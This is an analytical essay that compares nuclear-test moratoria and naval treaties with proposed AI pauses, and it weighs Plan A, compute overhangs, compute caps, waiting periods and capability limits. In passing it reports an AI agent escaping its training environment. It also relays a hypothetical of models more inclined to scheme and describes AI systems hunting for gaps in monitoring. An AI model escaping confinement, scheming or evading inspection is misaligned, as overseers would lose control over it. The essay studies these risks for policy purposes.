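Some of the means of testing have decayed. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* estimates that the United States would need 24 to 36 months to resume testing. During Trump's first term, officials ordered the Nevada site to cut its preparation time to as little as six months. Experts thought this unrealistic because the equipment had fallen into disrepair or vanished, according to The New York Times' *Trump's call to resume nuclear testing after decades*. But knowledge has continued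 to grow. The United States, Russia and China run experiments at their old test sites that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and all three maintain programs to keep the sites ready for testing, as the Arms Control Association notes. If they resumed testing, they could check decades of new calculations, so this moratorium may have built up an overhang that no country has yet used.

The country with the most test data has a reason to keep a testing pause in place. The United States carried out more than half of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear explosions. Experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if it resumed full tests, other countries would follow and have a chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge. The Soviet Union, which had conducted far fewer tests than the United States, ended the testing moratorium in 1961.

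The restraint is now under more pressure than at any time since the 1990s. Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban treaty in 2023. In October 2025, Trump announced that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reports that Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, repeated this in February 2026. The United States accuses China of a small secret test in June 2020, which China denies and which the monitoring data neither confirm nor rule out. *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026) reported in August that Yeaw was using the accusation to justify preparations for explosive tests.

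Even so, no country had openly resumed nuclear testing by mid-November 2026. On September 30, the United States set off chemical explosives in an experiment to improve its ability to detect hidden nuclear tests (Singh, 2026, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect*). The next week, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. Russia's representative in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, said in November that it would be too optimistic to rule out new tests, but that governments could still prevent them by keeping to their moratoria. He repeated that Russia would respond if others tested (RIA Novosti, 2026, *Россия примет меры при возобновления ядерных испытаний, заявил Ульянов*), so if one country resumed testing, others could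 quickly follow.

### What made breakout fast

Breakout is a rapid build-up by a party that leaves or breaks an agreement. The Soviet Union in 1961 is the clearest example. The other cases differ from it in ways that help separate the possible causes.

| Possible cause | Soviet tests, 1961 | Warships, 1937 to 1945 | North Korean missiles, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories kept running | Yes | Yes, for permitted ships | Yes |
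| Secret preparation | Probably a year or more | Japanese cheating | Partly, though it paraded the new missile |
| Notice | One day | Two years | A veiled threat weeks earlier |
| One side readier | Soviet Union | Japan at first, then the United States | Only North Korea had halted |

Factories kept running in all three cases, and it is hard to see how any of these countries could have moved so fast without them. Short notice affected who got ahead more than how fast countries built. Britain had two years' warning and could start new battleships the day the limits ended, so warning didn't prevent a race. The Soviet Union gave one day's warning in 1961, and as a result it was the only country testing in the atmosphere for almost eight months.

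Kennedy's answer was to stay ready to test. In January 1963 he postponed underground tests during new talks, but said that the country could resume "at any time" and would not accept another indefinite moratorium (Kennedy 1963, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*). A country gains less from preparing in secret when its opponent is ready too. But if every party stays ready, they will all start testing again at once when an agreement collapses. The long moratorium since the 1990s suggests that when the leading country would need two or three years to resume a full program, it has less to gain from leaving on impulse, though it is also more exposed to a rival that has prepared in secret.

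### What carries over to AI

Retained factories are the closest match to AI data centers, which would keep running existing models under a pause on training alone. A lab could move the chips in those data centers to a training run much faster than a shipyard could build a carrier. The *Essex*, the first of the large wartime American carriers, took 20 months from the laying of its keel to entering service.

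Secret preparation would probably be easier too. The Soviets had to move crews, aircraft and instruments to remote test sites, and they still surprised the United States. An AI lab could collect data, write training software and test methods on small models in its normal offices. The final training run would be harder to hide if it needed a very large data center, so inspectors would be more likely to catch the restart than the preparation for it.

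Even without cheating, one country could end a pause better prepared to restart than another. If one country told its labs to move their researchers to other work while a second let its labs continue small experiments, the second would restart faster. A country that kept more chips installed would also have an advantage.

Governments are more likely to drop an arms agreement when they fear war with each other, and then they also spend more and accept more risk. The round-number example leaves out this danger because it assumes that developers return to normal work when a pause ends. If an AI pause collapsed in a crisis like that of 1961, labs would have both the accumulated chips and orders to use them quickly. A planned end in calmer times would release the same chips with less pressure to use them. None of the three cases tests a planned end, because no one had set the limits to last until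 safety research was finished.

AI also differs from these weapons in who pays for it. Governments buy warships and bombs, and they buy fewer when they feel safe. AI companies would still have customers and rivals after a pause, even if relations between countries were good, so a rush could follow even without a threat of war.

The comparison fails most seriously because a more capable AI model can speed up research on the next one, while weapons do not help design their successors. The 50-megaton bomb gave Soviet scientists data, but they still had to do the research themselves. With steady progress, a country that restarts eight months early keeps the same lead. If AI doubled the speed of research every eight months, that country's lead in capability would also double every eight months, even though its rival was still only eight months behind. The United States could recover from a late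 start in 1962 by testing more that year than the Soviet Union did, but a country eight months behind in AI might not be able to catch up by working harder.

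## Scenario studies in which software stops and chips accumulate

The history of arms control can't show what happens when an agreement on self-improving AI breaks down, because warheads and warships never sped up the research behind their successors. Some forecasters study such a breakdown by writing scenarios, year-by-year stories detailed enough for readers to check whether each step follows from the last. Larsen (2026) argues in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that abstract plans are hard to judge because they are meant to fit many possible futures. He thinks that working out a plan concretely even once makes hidden difficulties and contradictions easier to find.

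Larsen is one of the forecasters behind Plan A, and readers soon tested it this way. The scenario puts American data centers in Mongolia. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that Mongolia's power grid could supply only about two of the largest recent training runs. The reply was that companies would build new power plants along with the data centers. This explanation removes a contradiction but doesn't make the move to Mongolia more likely.

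A scenario can't show how likely its own events are. If a plan needs ten independent steps and each has an 80 percent chance of happening, the whole plan has about an 11 percent chance, however well the steps fit together. Timewell (2026) reports that Plan A puts its own chances at 3 to 15 percent and those of an open race to superintelligence at 25 to 50 percent. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* says that Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, thought the optimistic tone made it unclear which events Plan A recommends and which it includes for realism.

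### A deal that slows software

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, presents a scenario as a recommendation. In it, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains its assumptions in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The scenario assumes that the American government makes only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when it would benefit.

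The two governments first take control of the supply of new chips, find about 98.5 percent of the existing ones, and move them to licensed data centers that both sides can inspect. Companies then keep training stronger models under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at the level of top human experts. AI systems at that level spend the following years on alignment research, until people trust AI enough to give it some of the powers of government.

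Capability therefore keeps rising for part of the decade, mostly because companies add compute, while algorithms improve slowly. The authors prefer this partly because algorithms are information and spread easily, so a covert project can copy less from the licensed companies if they rely less on new algorithms. One reader asked why a covert Chinese project would need more than ten years to finish about one year's work. An author answered that it would have roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world would have about 200 million at the start of 2029, half of them used for AI research.

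Larger models may also be easier to supervise. A company with plenty of chips can run a very large model that reasons in words people can read, while a company with few chips has more reason to use a smaller model that reasons in neuralese, internal numbers that people can't read. Forethought agrees that this is a big advantage of growth through compute. Governments can also reverse a build-up of chips by destroying them, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm.

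Alexander gives several reasons for not waiting much longer than 2040. One is that the deal might fall apart, as the Iran nuclear agreement did after barely two years. Another is that a country training models on the hidden 1.5 percent of chips might reach superintelligence some time after the first decade. The authors therefore expect the deal to weaken over time, while the stock of chips under it keeps growing.

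### How much faster a collapse would be

Forethought compares these chips to dry tinder that builds up in a city while it holds back a fire. In the project's figures, the world's compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude, or about fivefold, each year from 2030. Three years at that rate multiplies it by 10^2.1, or about 126, which Forethought rounds to 100. One more year at the same rate, followed by six years at 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, multiplies the total by about 80, which Forethought also rounds to 100.

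The next step uses the project's estimate that ten times the compute makes takeoff about five times faster. If f is that factor and compute has risen tenfold n times, then

speed-up = f^n

With f at 5, a collapse in 2033 makes takeoff 25 times faster (5²), and a collapse in 2040 makes it about 600 times faster (5⁴). A takeoff that would have lasted a year then lasts two weeks after a 2033 collapse, or 14 hours after a 2040 collapse.

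The factor of five is uncertain. Larsen's best guess is that a tenth of the compute makes takeoff six times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. In Gan's model, where four times the compute doubles research speed, the factor is about 3.2. The table applies each figure to a takeoff that would otherwise last a year.

| Speed-up from ten times the compute | Takeoff after a collapse in 2033 | Takeoff after a collapse in 2040 |
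|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold (Gan) | 5 weeks | Under 4 days |
| 3.5-fold (low end of Larsen's range) | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5-fold (Forethought) | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6-fold (Larsen's best guess) | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8-fold (high end of Larsen's range) | 6 days | 2 hours |

Every row describes a very fast takeoff, so Forethought's worry about 2033 doesn't depend on the exact factor. By 2040 the differences between rows have compounded. If inspectors needed two days to confirm a violation, they would be just in time in the first two rows and far too late in the others.

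The scenario assumes that compute grows fivefold a year, about twice the 2.6-fold growth that Epoch AI measured recently, and depends on AI and robots to speed up construction. At the recent rate, compute would grow about 18-fold by 2033, and takeoff would last seven weeks instead of two. The 600-fold figure is for the whole world's chips as one pool. In the scenario, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute in 2040, down from 80 percent before the deal. If it broke the deal alone, its takeoff would last about a day, about 350 times faster than with its pre-deal chips.

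A bigger weakness is that Larsen's range describes how much a shortage of compute slows research. A surplus may not speed it up by the same factor, because some steps take time no matter how many chips a lab has. If these steps make up 5 percent of a one-year takeoff, or 18 days, and everything else goes as fast as Forethought calculates, takeoff would last about 32 days after a collapse in 2033 and 19 days after one in 2040. The first hundredfold rise in compute would still be very dangerous, but the second would add much less danger.

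### Published algorithms that nobody may use

Plan A's stock of published but banned algorithms would make takeoff after a collapse even faster, because a country that broke the deal could start using them almost at once. If the algorithms made every chip ten times as effective, and this helped research as much as having ten times the chips, takeoff after a collapse in 2033 would be 125 times faster instead of 25 times, and a year's progress would take about three days.

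The authors expect publication to keep this stock small, because companies can't profit much from discoveries they have to share. But researchers like to publish, and such a rule might make the work more attractive to some of them. When an interviewer raised this objection with Romeo Dean of the project, he found it convincing and said that slowing algorithmic progress would have to depend mostly on regulators rather than openness.

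The risk also depends on the kind of method. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses evidence that much past progress came from methods that help more as compute grows, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer. A covert project with few chips would gain little from such methods, which makes publishing them safer, but a government that broke the agreement with a hundred times the old stock of chips would gain a lot.

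As chips and methods spread during the 2030s, more companies and countries could attempt a very fast takeoff. Forethought thinks this would make the deal less stable. A government that believes a rival could reach superintelligence within a week has a strong reason to try first.

### The threat to destroy data centers

To prevent this, Plan A relies on the threat of "mutually assured compute destruction." Nearly all American data centers would be in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China's would be in Canada, within American reach. Each country's chips would also need regular permission from the other to keep running. If one country broke the deal, the other would withhold permission and destroy the violator's data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed similar deterrence, in which states would sabotage any rival that tried to dominate the world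 through AI. Under Plan A, countries would deliberately make their own data centers easy to destroy.

The threat can work only if violations are detected quickly. Forethought doubts that inspectors could do this against an opponent with millions of expert-level AI systems looking for gaps in the monitoring. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) had raised the issue of detection against the earlier proposal. Much of the necessary equipment also doesn't exist yet. According to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the project's own assessment lists core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. However, one reader of Forethought's essay thought good enough verification of compute would answer most of the essay's doubts about the threat.

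Even after detecting a violation, a government would have to act within days or perhaps hours, possibly against troops sent to defend the data centers. Forethought suggests keeping each country's military away from its own data centers. A third power would make enforcement harder. If Europe caught up and its data centers were within China's reach but not America's, the United States would have to trust China to stop a European violation.

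Forethought worries most about whether a government would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation deters countries from launching a nuclear attack, but under Plan A it would discourage them from enforcing the deal. If the United States cheated and China destroyed American data centers, China would expect to lose its own. It could avoid this by ignoring the violation and joining the race.

China would also come out of the exchange weaker. Both countries would keep reserve chips in storage, matching what they had before the deal. In 2040, China would have 20 percent of the world's active compute and the United States 35 percent, but China would hold only 8 percent of the reserves and the United States 80 percent. Destroying the active chips would therefore reduce China's compute from more than half of America's to a tenth.

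Destroying data centers would not be enough either, because a country with chip factories and a large robot workforce could soon replace them. The scenario puts the factories and robots in exposed zones as well, so full enforcement would mean destroying most of the physical economy. Forethought notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against limits on exporting its chips, and it expects far stronger resistance to this arrangement. The threat is credible only while both governments firmly believe that a fast takeoff would endanger them too, and a new president might not believe it. Forethought mentions that AI systems could be allowed to carry out the destruction without human approval. This would remove the risk that leaders hesitate, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world's industry.

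### Freezing chips and letting software advance

The opposite design would ban new data centers and chip factories but let capability rise slowly through better software, whereas Plan S, which Plan A treats as a serious alternative, would be a full shutdown. Far fewer chips would accumulate under this design, so a collapse would be slower and governments would have less reason to fear one.

It is uncertain how slowly software would advance. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, a freeze on chips would automatically slow algorithmic progress, but the model excludes by assumption a software-only explosion, the main danger here. If AI researchers can make up for missing chips, regulators would also have to restrict research directly.

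They would find that hard, and Plan A has the same problem. In the discussion of the announcement, one reader answered the scenario with a shorter one. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset, and its model seems slightly smarter, though standard tests don't show it. By the time American officials have raised the matter with India, European and American companies have apparently copied the method. A month later, tests suggest that the new models are more inclined to scheme, and the president has to persuade other leaders to undo it. The reader doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, but was much more confident that they could control chips and factories. The story is no better as a forecast than Plan A, but it describes a task that Plan A's regulators would face repeatedly. If they missed an improvement, companies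 would apply it to a hundred times as many chips as under a hardware freeze.

Software-first progress also has drawbacks. AI systems would have to start using neuralese earlier, when only weaker models could help align them. Forethought answers that someone will have to learn to align such systems eventually. Under Plan A, more capable AI would do that work later, when there are far more chips. Better algorithms would also leak to covert projects, although companies could limit this by improving their security and favoring methods that need a lot of compute or work well only on their own hardware. The reader of Forethought's essay who was hopeful about verification also objected that software is less predictable than hardware, because someone might find a way to train AI on far less data.

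Forethought isn't sure which design is safer, but it would let software advance first because governments can add chips later more easily than they can destroy them. If neuralese models proved impossible to trust, for instance, governments could allow more chips, though building them would take years. This argument doesn't account for the fact that governments can't make anyone forget what researchers discover in the meantime, so covert projects could build on those discoveries after a later switch to hardware. The case for starting with software is therefore strongest if the best new methods need many chips.

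Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, concedes part of the criticism. He accepts that a version that held capability back mainly by limiting compute could deal with the dry tinder and would be easier to enforce. A contributor to the project from Lightcone favors something similar, with heavy restrictions on the supply of chips and no attempt to stop algorithmic progress, and thinks that in many cases the restrictions alone would gain 15 to 30 years. Nobody has yet worked out either version in as much detail as Plan A, so any contradictions in them are harder to see.

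### When the extra danger is worth accepting

Forethought concedes that the accumulated chips matter little to someone who is already very pessimistic. If takeoff without a deal has a 99 percent chance of killing everyone, making it a hundred times faster can hardly make things worse. The added danger is much greater if the default risk is 10 percent and a shortage of compute would have prevented a fast takeoff. Plan A would then supply the missing chips, and its collapse could cause a fast takeoff that would not otherwise have happened.

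Invented numbers can illustrate how far apart these two views are. In this example, the deal cuts the risk to a fifth of its default level if it holds. For the pessimist, the risk is about 20 percent if the deal holds and 100 percent if it collapses, so Plan A is still better than no deal unless the chance of collapse is above about 99 percent. For the optimist, the risk is 2 percent if the deal holds and 50 percent if it collapses, so Plan A increases the overall risk if the chance of collapse is above about 17 percent.

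These figures compare Plan A only with having no deal. A pessimist who accepts Plan A on these terms might still prefer to freeze chips, since a slower collapse would leave more time to agree on a new deal. The optimist has an even stronger reason to freeze them, because if limited compute prevents a fast takeoff, a freeze would keep that limit in place.

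## Rules for restarting gradually

A regulator could reduce the danger of a sudden collapse, like the one Forethought fears for Plan A, by letting developers use accumulated chips in stages or by slowing development without stopping it. Employees, executives and forecasters proposed several such rules in the second half of 2026. The proposals differ in how much compute, knowledge or unused capability would be available to developers if a government dropped the rule.

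### A training limit that doubles every six months

One possible rule limits the compute of any single training run and raises the limit on fixed dates. Suppose that when a pause ends, developers could do runs 16 times larger than their last ones. If the limit starts at the size of those last runs and the regulator doubles it every six months, it will allow the larger runs after four doublings, or two years.

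This assumes that no more chips accumulate once the release begins. If the compute available for a run keeps doubling every year, the limit gains on it by only one doubling a year, and the release takes four years. For a gap of D doublings, a limit that doubles L times a year and available compute that doubles G times a year, the release takes

T = D / (L − G)

years. If L is no larger than G, the gap never closes.

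The table shows how much larger training runs could suddenly become if a government repealed the limit partway through.

| Months since the restart | Limit | Jump on repeal if no more chips accumulate | Jump on repeal if compute keeps doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16-fold | 16-fold |
| 6 | 2 | 8-fold | 11-fold |
| 12 | 4 | 4-fold | 8-fold |
| 18 | 8 | 2-fold | 6-fold |
| 24 | 16 | None | 4-fold |
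| 48 | 256 | None | None |

Better algorithms make effective compute grow faster than the scheduled limit. If efficiency triples every year while the limit quadruples, the effective compute of the largest permitted run grows 12-fold a year, twice the 6-fold growth in the round-number example without a pause. Any schedule that closes the gap has to exceed the normal pace for a while. A regulator who allowed only the normal pace would avoid this faster growth, but the 16-fold gap would remain, and a later government could allow the whole jump in a day.

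How long the release takes also depends on where the limit starts. In Zach Stein-Perlman's 2023 example, someone would build powerful AI with a run of 10³⁰ operations if there were no pause. A limit of 10²³ is 10 million times lower. If it doubled every six months, it would take almost 12 years to reach 10³⁰, even if the compute available to developers stopped growing at that level. A limit of 10²⁸ is only 100 times lower, so the same schedule would take a little over three years. The higher limit is much easier to lift gradually, but it protects people less, since developers might reach powerful AI without exceeding it.

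### Four options for the US government

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that 1,134 employees of AI companies signed the open letter on pacing in July 2026. The letter didn't propose a particular limit, and many commentators took it as a call for a pause. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that takes the car from 65 to 10,000 miles per hour.

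About a week after the letter, the AI Futures Project published four options for American regulators. It suggested starting with the simplest, then moving to better but harder ones, and using only one of the middle two.

| Option | What it limits | How the limit moves | What still accumulates | If the government drops it overnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pause | All compute must serve customers | It stays until another option is ready | Chips, training data and cheaper ways to run models | Labs can move the whole stock of chips to research and training |
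| Minimum shares | At least 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety | Regulators adjust the shares as they measure capability | Chips | Labs can return to using most of their compute for capability research |
| Older models | Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | The cutoff date moves forward every day | Newer models that labs may not use for research | Labs can use their newest models for research the same day |
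| Risk limit | Each company's estimated existential risk, at about 1 percent a month | It follows new evidence, including what China does | Chips, and methods that assessors consider too dangerous | Labs can use those methods at once |

The second option depends on telling safety research apart from capability research, which regulators would find very hard. The project would therefore make companies publish the code and results of any work they count towards the safety share. A company that counted capability research as safety work would then be paying for research that benefits its competitors. Because too much openness could also make the safety work less useful, the project would start the safety share at about 5 percent and raise it to 25 percent once the system worked.

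The customer share has a loophole too. A lab could rent its models to an outside firm, have the firm generate training data with them, and buy the data back. The project would therefore forbid labs from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

The risk limit comes closest to what regulators want, because it slows a company down only when that makes people safer. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. The example limit is very high, though. If three companies each ran a risk of 1 percent a month, the chance of catastrophe within a year would be about 30 percent. The project itself contrasts the figure with American aviation rules, which allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours.

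A limit based on estimates of existential risk is also easier to abuse. Anyone can check whether a company used 70 percent of its compute for customers, but a risk estimate is a judgment. A government could push assessors to be harder on a company it disliked, and companies would push for lower estimates. An assessor who gave in to a company would let it speed up without anyone formally repealing the rule.

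### Moving compute away from capability research

In November, two members of the project worked out a version of the second option in more detail. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log every job that runs on their chips, classify each as capability research or something else, and publish the totals after an independent audit. Their plan would then cap the share of compute that goes to capability research. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or a full shutdown.

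Companies have started to publish some of the necessary information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes sharing three measures, including the allocation of compute, and gives a snapshot of the company's own figures. Auditing would be harder under a real cap, because companies would have a reason to misreport their work. In supplements to the November plan, Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method could not handle such misreporting, but think extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a lab with a 15 percent cap could secretly be using 21 percent.

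In one of the plan's illustrations, a lab uses 66 percent of its compute for capability research before any cap. A 15 percent cap would cut that compute by a factor of 4.4, and it would rise by the same factor if the government dropped the cap overnight. In Gan's model, where four times the compute doubles research speed, research would then go about twice as fast as the day before.

That factor stays the same no matter how long the cap lasts, because the compute allowed under a 15 percent cap grows with the lab's stock, without anyone having to raise the limit. Under a full pause, the compute that developers could start using when it ends grows every year. If the lab's stock grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips has recently, then after about 19 months the capped lab would be using as much compute for capability research as it did before the cap.

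A cap could also make the restart after a full pause much more gradual. Suppose the same lab has 100 units of compute and uses 66 for research, then does no capability research for a year while its stock grows 2.6-fold. If it restarts with a 15 percent cap, it can use 39 units for research, which is less than before the pause even though its stock of chips has more than doubled.

According to the AI Futures Project, a fixed share gains most of its time at fairly low levels of capability, whereas extra time is most useful late in the intelligence explosion. To slow progress at that stage, regulators would have to keep lowering the share while the compute outside it grew, which would also make the jump on repeal larger. For example, lowering the cap from 15 to 5 percent would triple the jump from 4.4-fold to 13-fold.

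Regulators could also shift compute from serving customers to safety research, without cutting capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds that this doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, so it creates no overhang. In a scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the shift lowers the chance to 51 percent, as long as labs do most of the safety work early. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research, with the same loss to customers, lowers it by less than one percentage point more. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent, the shift lowers it to 14 percent. These results depend on Gan's assumptions about how much safety research can achieve and how much service customers can be made to give up. But they suggest that some of the benefit people expect from a slowdown could come from more safety research,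 with no restart to manage.

### Waiting before a new model does research

Waiting periods limit the models that labs use for research rather than the chips. Amodei's September essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Two months later, he added a specific speed limit on AI that improves AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines a law that would also cover risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would initially make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

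Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will try a shorter version itself by waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how long these waits would delay two milestones, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how long they would delay superintelligence.

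| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The estimates are similar partly because both use the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff, so they don't confirm each other. The delays are so short because researchers keep working during the wait with the best AI model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. That reason should hold in other models of takeoff too. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not gain the extra year or two he hopes for.

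Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher. He had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour, and Amodei's first proposal to slowing down to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the slower speed to 85. If six more generations of models separate today's AI from the most dangerous kind, which Häggström considers an optimistic assumption, waiting 14 days after each adds up to 84 days.

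Shorter waits cause a smaller jump in capability when they end. If a government dropped a 90-day wait overnight, labs could start using models at most three months newer than their current ones, and no extra chips would have built up. A nine-month wait would cause a larger jump, especially if progress were fast. If AI were improving at four times its normal speed, labs would gain three years' worth of ordinary progress in their research tools on the day the rule ended.

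*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) slightly favors compute caps over waiting periods but recommends both if politics allows. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later, when labs depend more on their newest models. Another benefit of waiting periods, according to the AI Futures Project, is that labs would often release models to the public before using them for their own research. Outsiders would then have time with each model before it could help build the next one.

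### A six-week delay that gains about three days

Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and improve its alignment work. No security incident had forced the delay. He called the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

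In Lifland's model, the same six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. On this estimate, Anthropic recovers more than 90 percent of the lost time because its other research continued, including work on algorithms that benefits the delayed run. This is a small version of the pattern that proponents of the overhang argument expect, and it explains why the AI Futures Project wants to limit research itself.

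Amodei's figure and Lifland's can both be right, because a company can fall six weeks behind its rivals on its next product without much effect on when the most dangerous models arrive.

OpenAI stopped more of its work in September. Constantin reports that it paused both training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from its isolated training environment. Data on how quickly OpenAI's and Anthropic's models improved after these two interruptions would be the most direct evidence yet of how much lost progress a lab makes up after a pause.

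### Limits on the capability of models

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits, without a fixed timetable, on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. According to Constantin, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before crossing each one. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

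Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends perplexity as a measure. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower scores are better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central idea, which is that developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to reach a specific milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

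A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on training compute. Better algorithms let a lab train a more capable model within a compute limit, but they also improve the model's perplexity score, so a perplexity limit would still apply.

But perplexity measures only the first stage of training. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all the company's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. If regulators had set a limit just beyond GPT-4 in 2023, labs could have made most of that progress without crossing it.

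In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures in reply and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan thinks perplexity is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes models capable, labs can easily game it, and a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Labs that could not improve their base models would instead accumulate skill in post-training, which they could apply to a stronger base model as soon as the limit moved.

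Scores are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per piece and makes them look closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees replied that this would be easy to correct for.

Faster progress also leaves little time to agree on the next limit before labs reach it. Cotra and Denain (2026) describe a recent speed-up in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. They report that OpenAI's scores (on a logarithmic scale) fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and have fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. A lab would have taken about 11 months to cross that range at the old rate, but would take about seven weeks at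 the new one.

If a capability limit held for years and then disappeared, the jump in capability could be as large as the one after a pause on large training runs. Zach Stein-Perlman objected in a discussion of Pachocki's proposal that labs would keep accumulating better algorithms under such a limit. He thought the limit might then end suddenly, for instance after China stole those algorithms. In the round-number example, a lab held at the same capability for two years could have 36 times the effective compute it was allowed to use. The milestones make this worse, because nobody knows how long the safety research will take. Stein-Perlman doubts that researchers will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to continue.

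### Whether to pause before pacing

Amodei wants to slow AI down but calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed this last point. None of the three reasons is about an overhang, and a pause that ended very gradually would still face the first two.

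In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) comes closer to the overhang argument. He calls it a blunder to halt AI progress and resume it later in a worse position. He prefers pacing because it would let governments speed up or slow down development depending on how well institutions were coping.

Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible. The US government would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and the pause would show China that it was serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he says little about international agreements. The AI Futures Project thinks reducing the risks that much will take many years,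 far longer than the United States could stay ahead by itself.

Pausing first is also practical because a government could, with almost no preparation, order companies to use all their compute for customers, while audited shares and risk assessments take time to set up. If the regulator finished setting these up during the pause, it could let development restart under a cap like the one described above. If it didn't, the pause would probably end with no limit or drag on while more chips accumulated. The project recommends trial versions of the later rules now, starting with a safety share of 5 to 20 percent.

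### Who could hold the limit

A gradual release works only if somebody can keep developers below the limit while they own the chips to exceed it. They gain the most from exceeding it at the start, when most of the gap remains. A four-year release also has to stay in place through at least one American presidential election. Lotz reports growing calls in Washington for new restrictions on AI, but voters could want cheaper and better models a few years later, or blame the limit if China took the lead.

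A unilateral American slowdown would face that pressure. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. The project says the United States could speed up again if China was about to overtake it. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) bases its case for American pacing on the United States having about nine times as much compute for AI as China. More compute lets a country run more AI researchers and experiments, so it could recover lost ground.

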